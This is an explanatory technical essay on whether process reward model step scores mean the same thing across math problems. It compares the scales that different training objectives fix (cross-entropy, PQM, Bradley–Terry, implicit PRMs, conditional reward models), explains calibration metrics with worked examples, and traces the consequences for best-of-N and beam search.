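# Whether step-level reward scores mean the same thing across problems, and what that changes for search

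## What step scores are and what they are compared with

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model adapted to grade reasoning one step at a time. Given a problem and the solution so far, it returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for the latest step. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where a second language model, the generator, writes many attempts at a problem, and a search procedure uses the step scores to decide which attempts to keep. All such procedures treat a higher score as better, and some also treat 0.8 on one problem as equivalent to 0.8 on another.

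*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports how often its generator, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, solved two problems. The generator correctly calculated the mean of thirty students' test marks in 93.5% of attempts, but correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in only 0.1%, because few attempts found the identities that help. Suppose a PRM gives 0.8 to a half-finished solution of each problem. Do the two scores mean the same thing? A score of 0.8 could be read as the chance that the generator, continuing from there, reaches the right answer (the success probability), or as the chance that no step so far is wrong (the validity probability). On the trigonometry problem, these two probabilities may be very different.

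### How a PRM is built and trained

An ordinary language model ends in a layer, called its head, that turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. One way to make a PRM is to replace this head with one that outputs a single number. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the head of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models with two linear layers and trained the output at the last token of each step. Other teams keep the original head and use the probability that the model gives to the favourable label as the step score. Lightman and colleagues train the model to predict one label token after each step, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, reserve two special tokens, one for steps with potential and one for steps without.

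The meaning of a step score depends on the training labels. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labels of this kind are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced the human judge with a count. They take a prefix (a problem together with the first steps of a solution), let a language model finish it several times, and check the final answers. Each completion is a rollout. If $N$ rollouts give answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the count yields either a hard or a soft label for the step:

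$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

If three of a step's eight rollouts succeed, its hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.375. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and trained on hard labels, which fit a standard language-model training pipeline. For a step with label $y$ and score $r$, training minimises the cross-entropy $-[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,]$, which pulls the score towards 1 for good steps and towards 0 for bad ones. *Athena* (2025), a paper on PRMs for problems with images, criticises hard labels for depending on the number of rollouts, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that completes the solution.

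A language model can also judge the steps and label them directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues combined this method with rollouts, keeping a solution only when both methods located the error in the same place. This left about 40% of their data. People and rollouts are still the main sources of labels, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), which proposes getting them from a formal proof checker instead.

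Comparing whole solutions requires combining each one's step scores into a single number. Suppose a solution has step scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Lightman and colleagues multiply them to get 0.68, which can be read as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, 0.8. *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners* (2025) tries both the minimum and the last step's score, 0.95. The rule seems to matter little for choosing among solutions to the same problem. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. But the product shrinks as solutions get longer. Five steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.77, and ten multiply to 0.60. So with the product, problems that need solutions of different lengths get different solution scores even when every step has the same score.

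### Best-of-N and beam search on one problem

In best-of-N, the generator writes N full solutions, the PRM scores each one, and the procedure returns the solution with the highest score. With N = 4 and scores of 0.35, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.77, it returns the second solution. The PRM does not affect how the generator writes the solutions.

Beam search uses the PRM earlier. The generator proposes several candidates at each step, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring ones for the next (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*). The table shows a run on one problem, with invented scores. Each round has four candidates, and the search keeps two and extends each twice, which is one of the settings that *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) tested.

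| Round | Candidates and the scores of their latest steps | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.90, B 0.70, C 0.60, D 0.30 | A, B |
| 2 | A1 0.50, A2 0.65, B1 0.80, B2 0.40 | B1, A2 |
| 3 (solutions complete) | A2a 0.55, A2b 0.72, B1a 0.85, B1b 0.60 | B1a |

The winner descends from B, which came second in the first round, so a search that kept only the top candidate would have lost it. C may also have been the start of a good solution, but the search can't return to a candidate it has dropped, so an error in an early score can rule out a good solution.

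*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) found that the effect of beam search on accuracy depended on the scorer. When the search kept four candidates and scored them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the generator itself, accuracy stayed about the same for a Qwen generator and fell by 5.4 points for a Llama and 3.9 for a Mistral. With a PRM as the scorer and everything else the same, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama, and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. The search only compared prefixes of solutions to the same problem, so these gains are not evidence that a score means the same thing across problems.

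### Three comparisons, one of them often misnamed

Within a single solution, step scores help locate a mistake. If the first five steps score 0.9 and the sixth scores 0.2, the sixth is the likely mistake. A within-problem comparison ranks different solutions to the same problem, as best-of-N does, or prefixes of those solutions, as beam search does. A cross-problem comparison ranks solutions to different problems against each other, or applies one threshold to all of them.

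Lightman and colleagues used PRM scores in two ways that presuppose a common scale across problems. First, they wanted to show their labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, meaning solutions with a wrong final answer and a high PRM score. They tried picking the top K for each problem and also the top K from the whole dataset, which ranks solutions to thousands of problems in one list. Later, they used their large PRM to label training data for smaller ones. For every problem, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%, a cut-off they chose because the PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels.

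The literature uses the term "cross-sample" for comparisons both within one problem and across problems. Zhang, Shan and colleagues, who propose a PRM called the conditional reward model, use it for beam search when the search ranks entirely distinct reasoning paths for the same question (such as A2 against B1 in the table, but not A1 against A2, which share a first step). They also use it when they rank responses to many questions in a single list. They treat a competing method's weaker results in best-of-N and beam search as confirmation that it lacks cross-sample comparability, although those results involve only within-problem comparisons.

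A PRM can rank solutions correctly within each problem but incorrectly across problems. Suppose it scores two solutions to an easy problem at 0.9 (right) and 0.8 (wrong), and two solutions to a hard problem at 0.6 (right) and 0.2 (wrong). Best-of-2 picks the right solution for both problems, but a pooled ranking of all four solutions puts the wrong one at 0.8 above the right one at 0.6.

### Measuring ranking and calibration

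The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well a pooled ranking puts right solutions at the top. To compute it, go down the list from the highest score. At each position $k$, note the precision $P_k$, the share of solutions so far that are right, and the recall $R_k$, the share of all right solutions that have turned up by then. A standard estimate of the area is

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k .$$

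In the example, the right solutions are at positions 1 and 3, with precisions of 1 and 2/3, and each adds 1/2 to the recall, so the AUPRC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1. A random ordering of a long list gets roughly the share of right solutions in it, so AUPRCs from easy and hard datasets are not directly comparable. A PRM could also get a high AUPRC by recognising easy problems, whose solutions are mostly right, without distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones within any one problem.

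Scores are calibrated if, read as probabilities, they match observed frequencies. Suppose a PRM gives a score of 0.8 to ten prefixes, five from an easy problem and five from a hard one, and the generator finishes each prefix once. If eight of the ten completions are correct, the scores are calibrated overall. But if those eight are all five from the easy problem and three from the hard one, then 0.8 was too low for the easy problem and too high for the hard one, and the two errors cancelled.

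Two measures of calibration recur in this literature, and Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define both. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction $\hat{y}$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2 .$$

For the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average prediction and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_b$:

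$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr| .$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. The ten predictions of 0.8 have an ECE of zero because they fall into one bin with an accuracy of 80%, and their Brier score is 0.16. A better PRM that gave 1.0 to the easy prefixes and 0.6 to the hard ones would also have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.12. Park and colleagues warn that a model can get a low ECE by returning the dataset's average whatever the input, while the Brier score usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration. For the predictions of 0.8, computing ECE separately for each problem reveals an error of 0.2 on both the easy problem and the hard one.

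When Park and colleagues evaluate PRMs, they replace the single outcome with the share of successful rollouts from the prefix, which removes most of the luck. If the true rates in the example are 1.0 and 0.6, the constant 0.8 then gets a Brier score of 0.04 instead of 0.16. Published Brier scores computed in these two ways are therefore not comparable.

Neither good calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. A constant score of 0.8 is calibrated on the pooled data but cannot rank anything. Squaring every score in the beam-search table changes the calibration (0.90 becomes 0.81 and 0.70 becomes 0.49), yet the search keeps the same candidates in every round. Park and colleagues conclude that best-of-N and beam search need no calibration, even though they find that PRMs often overestimate success. This holds as long as the search compares the altered scores directly. When the solution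 score is a product of step scores, altering the step scores can change the order of the solutions. A solution with step scores of 0.9 and 0.4 beats one with 0.6 and 0.55 (0.36 against 0.33), but subtracting 0.3 from every step score reverses the order (0.06 against 0.075).

Squaring the scores also preserves their pooled ranking, provided the distortion is the same for every problem. If the distortion varies, the pooled ranking can be wrong even when best-of-N choices are unaffected. This can happen if a PRM adds 0.2 to every solution score on easy problems and nothing on hard ones. A rule that uses the score's value can go wrong even when the ranking is correct. Suppose a system draws fewer samples whenever the predicted chance of success passes 0.8. After squaring, a prefix with a true chance of 0.85 has a score of 0.72, so the system draws more samples on a problem that did not need them.

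## What each training objective fixes about the scale of a score

Training can settle only the features of a PRM's scores that affect the loss. If adding 0.2 to every score on one problem leaves the loss unchanged, the objective does nothing to keep that problem's scores comparable with scores on other problems. One can check each objective by writing down its loss and looking for changes to the scores that don't affect it.

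### Step classification with cross-entropy

Suppose a PRM cannot distinguish between the prefixes in a group, so it gives them all the same score $r$, and a share $p$ of them have the label 1. Its average cross-entropy on the group is the loss given earlier with $p$ in place of $y$, which is lowest when $r = p$. For $p = 0.8$, the loss is 0.500 at a score of 0.8, 0.526 at 0.7 and 0.545 at 0.9. A PRM that reached the minimum would give a score of 0.8 only to groups in which 80% of the prefixes have the label 1, whatever the problem. Its scores could then be compared across problems, but only as probabilities of that particular label.

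A reward model trained on human labels scores whether steps are valid. Lightman and colleagues' labellers usually stopped at the first mistake, so each score estimates the probability that the latest step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product of the scores estimates the probability that all the steps so far are correct.

Rollout labels depend on the model that writes the rollouts. Let $q$ be that model's success probability from a given prefix. A soft label is on average equal to $q$, so a PRM trained on soft labels estimates the success probability. With Wang and colleagues' eight rollouts, a hard label is 1 with probability

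$$1 - (1-q)^8 .$$

The ideal hard-label score is 0.57 when the model completes a prefix correctly with probability $q = 0.1$, 0.90 when $q = 0.25$ and 0.996 when $q = 0.5$. A PRM trained on hard labels therefore gives almost the same score to a prefix that succeeds half the time and one that nearly always succeeds. Its scores still mean the same thing on every problem, namely the probability that this model succeeds at least once in eight tries. A stronger model might raise $q$ from 0.05 to 0.25 for the same prefix, which would raise the ideal score from 0.34 to 0.90. If the stronger model improves more on some problems than on others, the ranking of prefixes across problems can change too.

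### Valid prefixes that are unlikely to succeed

Validity and success probabilities differ because the generator can still make mistakes in the steps it has not yet written. In two invented five-step problems, the generator gets each new step wrong 2% of the time on the easy problem and 20% of the time on the hard one, and it never recovers from a mistake. The table follows a mistake-free solution to each problem.

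| Steps written | Validity, both problems | Success, easy problem | Success, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ideal validity score is the same in every row, while an ideal success score starts at a level set by the problem's difficulty and rises as fewer steps remain. Both can be perfectly calibrated, the first to whether a step is valid and the second to whether the solution succeeds.

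Real generators sometimes recover from mistakes, and a PRM is rarely certain that a prefix is valid. If $v$ is the validity probability, $a$ the chance of finishing correctly from a valid prefix, and $b$ the chance of finishing correctly from a prefix with a mistake in it, then

$$\text{success probability} = v\,a + (1-v)\,b .$$

If $v$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.05, the success probability is 0.77 on a problem where $a$ is 0.95 and 0.25 on one where $a$ is 0.3.

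Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, prove that step classification amounts to estimating success in one limiting case, where a correct step always leads to another correct step and a wrong step to another wrong one. In the formula, $a$ is then 1 and $b$ is 0. They also had a strong generator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, complete prefixes of 256 existing solutions, with 32 completions per prefix. It generally reached the right answer less than 15% of the time after a wrong step and more than 50% of the time after a correct one. So treating $b$ as 0 is close, but treating $a$ as 1 can be far off, and $a$ is the quantity that varies with the difficulty of the problem.

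### Ranking the steps of one solution

Li and Li's own PRM, the process Q-value model (PQM), is supposed to approximate the success probability $q$ on a log-odds scale, $Q = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. They derive an order that the values should follow and train the model on that order instead of on estimates of $q$. Under an ideal generator, $Q$ rises with every further correct step and falls with every further wrong one. All correct steps lie above $Q_0$, the value before the first step, and all wrong steps lie far below it. The proof assumes that the generator is much more likely to follow a correct step with another correct step than with a mistake.

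The training loss rewards scores that follow this order, except that it ignores the order among wrong steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PQM}} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{\exp(Q_{c_t})}{\sum_{k=0}^{t}\exp(Q_{c_k}) + \sum_{w \in W}\exp(Q_w + \zeta)} .$$

Here $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the correct steps in order, $c_0$ stands for the starting point, $W$ is the set of wrong steps, and $\zeta$ is a margin that widens the gap between correct and wrong steps. Adding a constant to every $Q$ in the formula multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the conditional reward model, argue that PQM's scores have no consistent meaning across samples because shifting all of a solution's scores preserves the optimal ordering.

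The argument is right about the ordering, but the loss that Li and Li trained with leaves the scores less free to shift. They set $Q_0$ to 0 for every problem to simplify the computation, so adding a constant to the step scores alone changes the loss. For example, with a margin of 2, a solution with one correct step at 1 and one wrong step at −4 has a loss of 0.48. Adding 3 to both scores raises the loss to 1.38, because the wrong step is now at −1, too close to the fixed starting value of 0.

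In the simplest case, a solution with a single step and no margin, the fixed starting value turns the ranking loss into a classification loss. The sum in the formula is then the ordinary cross-entropy of that step's label, with $r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Q}}$ as the score, and it is again smallest when $r$ equals the probability of the label. A margin moves this minimum. With a margin of 4, one of the settings that Li and Li used, a single step that is right half the time gets a $Q$ of −2, which converts to a probability of 0.12. So PQM's loss fixes the scale of its scores to some extent, but doesn't make them match the success probability that defines $Q$.

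The fixed starting value also removes information about difficulty. For the two problems Lightman and colleagues reported, with success rates of 93.5% and 0.1%, the true values of $Q_0$ would be about 2.7 and −6.9. PQM's training replaces both with 0. Across problems, the loss then supports only a rough comparison by sign, with scores above zero for steps that keep the solution correct and below zero for mistakes. A prefix at 0.5 on one problem isn't necessarily as likely to succeed as a prefix at 0.5 on another.

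Even the sign of a score is unreliable in the trained model. Li and Li's appendix lists PQM's scores for seven solutions to two problems. All seven solutions begin with a correct step, but six of those first steps have negative scores. The margin may explain part of this, since it lowers the score of any step whose label is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also cite Corollary D.1 in Li and Li's appendix for the claim that PQM allows comparison only between two solutions that share the same correct prefix. The corollary shows only that when two solutions agree up to some point and then one takes a correct step and the other a wrong one, the correct step ranks higher. Li and Li offer it as an example of how their theorem extends from one solution to two, and they don't claim that comparison is impossible in other cases.

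Their main theorem also implies that a correct step in one solution outranks a wrong step in any other solution to the same problem. The two solutions have the same $Q_0$ even if they share no steps, and every correct step lies above that value while every wrong step lies below it. The theorem doesn't determine which of two correct steps from different solutions should score higher, and it gives no order between steps from problems with different values of $Q_0$.

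On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, PQM raised best-of-128 accuracy for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 51.4%, from 39.8% with cross-entropy. This doesn't show that PQM's scores are comparable across problems. Best-of-128 only compares solutions to the same problem, so adding a different constant to each problem's scores would not have changed the result.

### Preferences between answers to one prompt

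Reward models for chat assistants usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a judge preferred. The standard model of such data, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} .$$

Training maximises the probability of the observed preferences. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict that the first answer wins 73% of the time, and so do rewards of 7 and 6. More generally, replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where the constant can differ for every prompt, changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, states this as a formal proposition. The objective therefore supports comparisons only between answers to the same prompt.

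The freedom to add a constant to the scores comes as much from how people collect the data as from the formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where people vote on the answers of competing language models. One arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so a chain of comparisons could link any model to any other, leaving one free constant for the whole table. In typical reward-model data, each answer is compared only once, so the answers form thousands of unconnected pairs, each with its own free constant.

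Comparisons across prompts would remove this freedom. For instance, a judge could say whether a solution to an algebra problem is better than a solution to a geometry problem. If the comparisons within each of $n$ prompts are enough to connect its answers, $n-1$ suitably chosen cross-prompt comparisons would link all the prompts and leave only one constant undetermined overall. Sun and colleagues argue for cross-prompt comparisons and find no inherent advantage in keeping to a single prompt. For mathematics, however, the judge would need a clear criterion, because judging which solution is more likely to be correct could produce a different scale from judging which is more elegant.

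Sun and colleagues also point out that a reward model used to pick the best answer only has to rank the answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. The Bradley–Terry loss provides more than this, because it also fixes the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Neither the ranking nor the differences fix a threshold that would work for every prompt.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, extends preference training to unfinished answers. A standard reward model is trained only on its output at the last token, and its outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties. Writing $r_k$ for the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final output, they are

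$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (r_k - r_K)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2 ,$$

where training treats the later output in each bracket as a fixed target. The first penalty is smallest when $r_k$ equals the average final reward over the possible continuations. The second leads to the same average if one works backwards from the end, each output predicting the next. This makes the score after a prefix a value estimate, a forecast of how the answer will turn out if its continuation resembles the training data. Nikulkov notes that it does not measure the quality of the prefix itself, which puts it on the side of success rather than validity.

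The forecast is in the units of the final reward, however, which still have a free constant for each prompt. Both penalties contain only differences between scores on the same answer, so adding $c(x)$ to all the scores changes neither penalty. Two prefixes from different prompts can therefore both be forecast at 3 and have different prospects. Turning preference rewards into value estimates makes prefix scores more useful for search on one problem, but it doesn't make them comparable across problems.

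### Implicit PRMs and the division of a total

Yuan and colleagues, in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), proposed a PRM that needs no labels for individual steps. In the form that Nikulkov gives, the reward for a whole solution is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so this log ratio is a sum over tokens. Adding up the terms within each step gives a score for that step.

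Training an implicit PRM fits only the sum of a solution's step scores to the outcome. Changing the step scores from 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 to −0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 keeps the sum at 2.0, so the loss for that solution stays the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that implicit PRMs assign credit to steps ambiguously and that their step scores cannot be reliably compared across samples.

The division is less arbitrary than the example makes it look. A language model's probability for a prefix must equal the sum of its probabilities for all the completions of that prefix. It follows that

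$$\frac{\pi(\text{prefix})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{prefix})} = \text{average of } \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \text{ over the reference model's completions } y \text{ of the prefix} .$$

If two completions are equally likely under the reference model and have ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, the ratio for the prefix must be their average, 1.0. A model with the right total for every possible completion could therefore divide each total among the steps in only one way. Training covers a small sample of solutions, so in practice this constrains the division only loosely.

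Applied to an empty prefix, the same equation implies that the ratio averages exactly 1 over all the reference model's solutions to a problem. This limits the average ratio for right solutions, and the limit depends on how often the model solves the problem. Suppose the reference model has the success rates that Lightman and colleagues reported. On the problem it solves 93.5% of the time, the ratio for right solutions cannot average more than 1/0.935, or 1.07, so their total reward cannot average more than 0.07. On the problem it solves 0.1% of the time, the limits are 1,000 for the ratio and 6.9 for the total reward. A right solution to the hard problem can therefore have a far higher total than a right solution to the easy one.

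### Advantages

Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), reward a step for changing the chance of success. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, write the reward for step $i$ as

$$r_i = q_i + \alpha\,(q'_i - q'_{i-1}) ,$$

where $q_i$ is the current generator's success probability after step $i$, $q'_i$ is a second model's success probability after the same step, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The bracket is the advantage. In this case the freedom lies in the label itself: adding the same amount to the second model's success probabilities before and after a step leaves the advantage unchanged, whatever loss the PRM then uses to learn it.

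An advantage of 0.1 can come from a step that raises the success probability from 0.1 to 0.2 or from one that raises it from 0.85 to 0.95. Comparing advantages across problems is a valid way to compare progress in percentage points, but it doesn't show which prefix is more likely to succeed. The advantages along a solution add up to the current success probability minus the starting one. On a single problem, every solution has the same starting probability, so the sums rank prefixes just as success probabilities would. Across problems the starting probabilities differ, so a finished correct solution has a sum of 0.065 if the problem began at 93.5% and 0.999 if it began at 0.1%. The term $q_i$ in Setlur and colleagues' reward restores some information about the success probability itself, but a reward of 0.5 can then come from a success probability of 0.5 with no progress or from a lower one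 with more progress.

Lee and colleagues' own method also measures change, but without rollouts. They measure how much seeing the step changes a language model's log probability of the correct answer, then subtract the average change for several wrong answers. Raising the correct answer's probability from 2% to 4% counts as much as raising it from 20% to 40%, since both double it. They then subtract the median reward, divide by a measure of spread, squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1, and train a PRM on it with cross-entropy. The loss is lowest when the PRM predicts the average of these labels. A score of 0.5 from such a PRM corresponds to a step with the median reward, not to a 50% chance of anything.

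### The conditional reward model

Zhang and colleagues designed the conditional reward model (CRM) so that its scores would mean the same thing on every sample. It starts from the position $z$ of the first wrong step in a solution of $T$ steps. If there is no wrong step, $z$ is greater than $T$. For each step, the model outputs the chance of a mistake given that there has been none so far:

$$h(t) = \Pr(z = t \mid z \ge t) .$$

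To get through the first $t$ steps without a mistake, a solution has to get through each of them in turn, so the probability of no mistake so far is

$$S(t) = \Pr(z > t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h(k)) .$$

The probability that the first mistake comes exactly at step $t$ is the chance of surviving up to that point times the chance of failing there:

$$p(t) = h(t) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} (1 - h(k)) .$$

Here is a four-step solution with invented outputs.

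| Step | $h(t)$ | $S(t)$ | $p(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.342 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.274 | 0.068 |

The four values of $p(t)$ add up to 0.726, and together with the final $S$ of 0.274 they make 1.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a final answer is right exactly when the solution never entered a wrong state, so $S(T)$ is also the probability of a right answer. Training uses three losses:

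$$\mathcal{L}_S = -\log S(T), \qquad \mathcal{L}_W = -\log(1 - S(T)), \qquad \mathcal{L}_z = -\log p(z) .$$

Solutions with a right answer contribute $\mathcal{L}_S$, which is 1.30 in the example. Solutions with a wrong answer contribute both $\mathcal{L}_W$ and $\mathcal{L}_z$, which are 0.32 and 0.67 if the first mistake is at step 3.

$\mathcal{L}_S$ and $\mathcal{L}_W$ depend only on the product of all the factors, so they don't determine how that product is divided among the steps, much as in an implicit PRM. Swapping $h(1)$ and $h(3)$ in the example changes neither loss, but it lowers $p(3)$ from 0.513 to 0.018 and raises $\mathcal{L}_z$ from 0.67 to 4.02. Only $\mathcal{L}_z$ trains the model to locate the error. Zhang and colleagues' best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 was 56.6% with $\mathcal{L}_z$ and 38.2% without it.

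For reinforcement learning, where a generator trains on the scores, the reward for a step is $\log(1-h(t))$. These rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, which links them explicitly to the outcome. Beam search uses $S(t)$ itself as the score. Zhang and colleagues claim that $S(t)$ at any step has the same probabilistic meaning across samples and can therefore be compared on one scale.

As a statement about the definition, this is correct. Before the first step there can be no mistake, so $S$ starts at 1 on every problem, and no constant is free. But the property is not special to CRM. Written out, $\mathcal{L}_z$ is

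$$-\log h(z) - \sum_{k=1}^{z-1}\log(1-h(k)) ,$$

which is ordinary step-by-step cross-entropy, with $1-h(k)$ as the score and the labels stopping at the first mistake. $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the same cross-entropy for a solution without mistakes. That is essentially how Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM, and they too multiplied the step scores. CRM adds $\mathcal{L}_W$ and trains the product directly. Its objective has a clear advantage over PQM's in fixing a common scale, but no such advantage over plain step classification.

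The extra loss also moves the scores away from the probability they are meant to represent. Suppose solutions have one step and 20% of them are wrong. Each wrong solution counts twice, once in $\mathcal{L}_W$ and once in $\mathcal{L}_z$, so the total loss is lowest at $h = 0.33$, which gives a score of 0.67 even though 80% of the solutions are right. In this simple case, the same rule distorts the scores for every problem, so they are miscalibrated but can still be compared across problems.

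The source of the labels is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues trained CRM on Math-Shepherd's hard labels, and a valid step on a very hard problem can be labeled 0. If the model writing the rollouts succeeds once in a thousand tries, a valid step has a 0.8% chance of being labeled 1. The 0 label covers both real mistakes and valid steps that were too hard for one model to continue, and the share of each varies with difficulty. A CRM trained on human labels would not have this problem.

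### No mistake so far is not the same as success

Even with perfect labels and training, $S(t)$ describes only the steps already written. Zhang and colleagues define it that way, but elsewhere they call it the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer and use that description to explain CRM's gains in beam search. The two descriptions agree at the last step, but before then the chance of finishing correctly also depends on any mistakes in later steps.

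Suppose two prefixes on different problems both have $S(t) = 0.9$, with five steps left. If the chance of a mistake is 0.02 at each remaining step, the probability of a right answer is

$$0.9 \times 0.98^5 \approx 0.81 .$$

If it is 0.2 at each step, the probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.29 .$$

The number of remaining steps also matters. With a chance of 0.02 per step but twenty steps left, the probability is 0.60. So $S(t)$ can mean exactly the same thing on all three problems and still poorly predict where the generator will succeed.

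The two kinds of score also change differently over the course of a solution. $S(t)$ can never rise, because it is a product of factors no greater than 1, whereas success probability should rise as a solution gets through more of its steps without a mistake. Li and Li use this expected rise to test other PRMs. In one of their examples, a PRM trained with cross-entropy gave three correct steps scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.85, and they count the decline as a fault. It would be a fault in an estimate of success, but a slow decline is reasonable in an estimate of validity, since every new step adds another chance of a mistake.

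Multiplying CRM's $S(t)$ by a forecast of the chance that the remaining steps are correct would give an estimate of success. That forecast would have to come from outside CRM, because $h$ can only be computed for a step that has already been written, and it would depend on the generator that writes the remaining steps.

### A free constant that training may not use

A loss that permits a different constant for every problem doesn't show that a trained network has one, though Zhang and colleagues make that inference about PQM. The same network scores all the problems, so to add 3 on one and nothing on another, it would have to compute that difference from the text. The loss doesn't favor such a difference, but it also doesn't correct one that appears as a side effect of training on something else.

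The structure of the network may provide some of the missing scale. Sun and colleagues analyse reward models that compute the reward from an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer together. If the reward changes smoothly with the embedding, two similar problems will get similar constants even if no judge compared an answer to one with an answer to the other. This gives much less assurance for very different problems.

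Nikulkov's experiments show that the form of a loss is not enough to predict how a trained network will set the scores the loss leaves unconstrained. They tested whether a reward model could tell which of two answers to a prompt was better from the first half of each. A standard Llama 3.1 8B reward model, whose loss ignored the scores before the last token, was right 51.1% of the time, close to chance. An implicit PRM built on the same model was right 79.8% of the time, although its loss constrained only the totals. With the two added penalties, Nikulkov's model reached 84.7%. Each comparison was between answers to the same prompt, so these results don't measure constants that differ between prompts.

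Losses that do fix a scale call for the same caution, because the trained model may not match that scale. Nikulkov's penalties are minimized when scores equal the expected final reward, but the trained models only approximated it, with larger errors for shorter prefixes. A PRM trained with cross-entropy can be right on average but wrong on particular kinds of problem, for instance if its training data contained few hard ones, so whether 0.8 means the same thing on two problems has to be measured.

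## Which search decisions depend on comparable scores

If a score of 0.8 means different things on two problems, a search that divides its effort between them may make different choices than it would with comparable scores, although a search that works on one problem at a time can still make the same choices.

### On a single problem, order is enough

Let $s(x)$ be the score by which a search ranks a candidate $x$, and let $f$ be any strictly increasing function, so that a larger input always gives a larger output. For any two candidates $x$ and $x'$,

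$$f(s(x)) > f(s(x')) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s(x) > s(x') .$$

Replacing $s$ with $f(s)$ leaves the candidates in the same order, so best-of-N returns the same solution.

In the first round of beam search, both scores rank the same candidates in the same order, so the search keeps the same ones. The generator doesn't use the scores, so with the same random draws it extends those prefixes in the same way. The second round therefore starts with the same candidates, and so does every later round.

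This argument applies to each problem separately, so $f$ can differ between problems. A PRM could output $s$ on one problem, $s^2$ on the next and $(s+9)/10$ on a third, where a poor prefix with $s = 0.3$ would get 0.93. Best-of-N and beam search would still keep the same candidates as if the PRM had output $s$ on all three problems.

The result also applies to cut-offs that move with the scores. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a search that scores each prefix partway through a step and keeps the top $1/M$. With 16 prefixes and $M = 4$, it keeps the four with the highest scores, whether those scores are near 0.9 or near 0.2.

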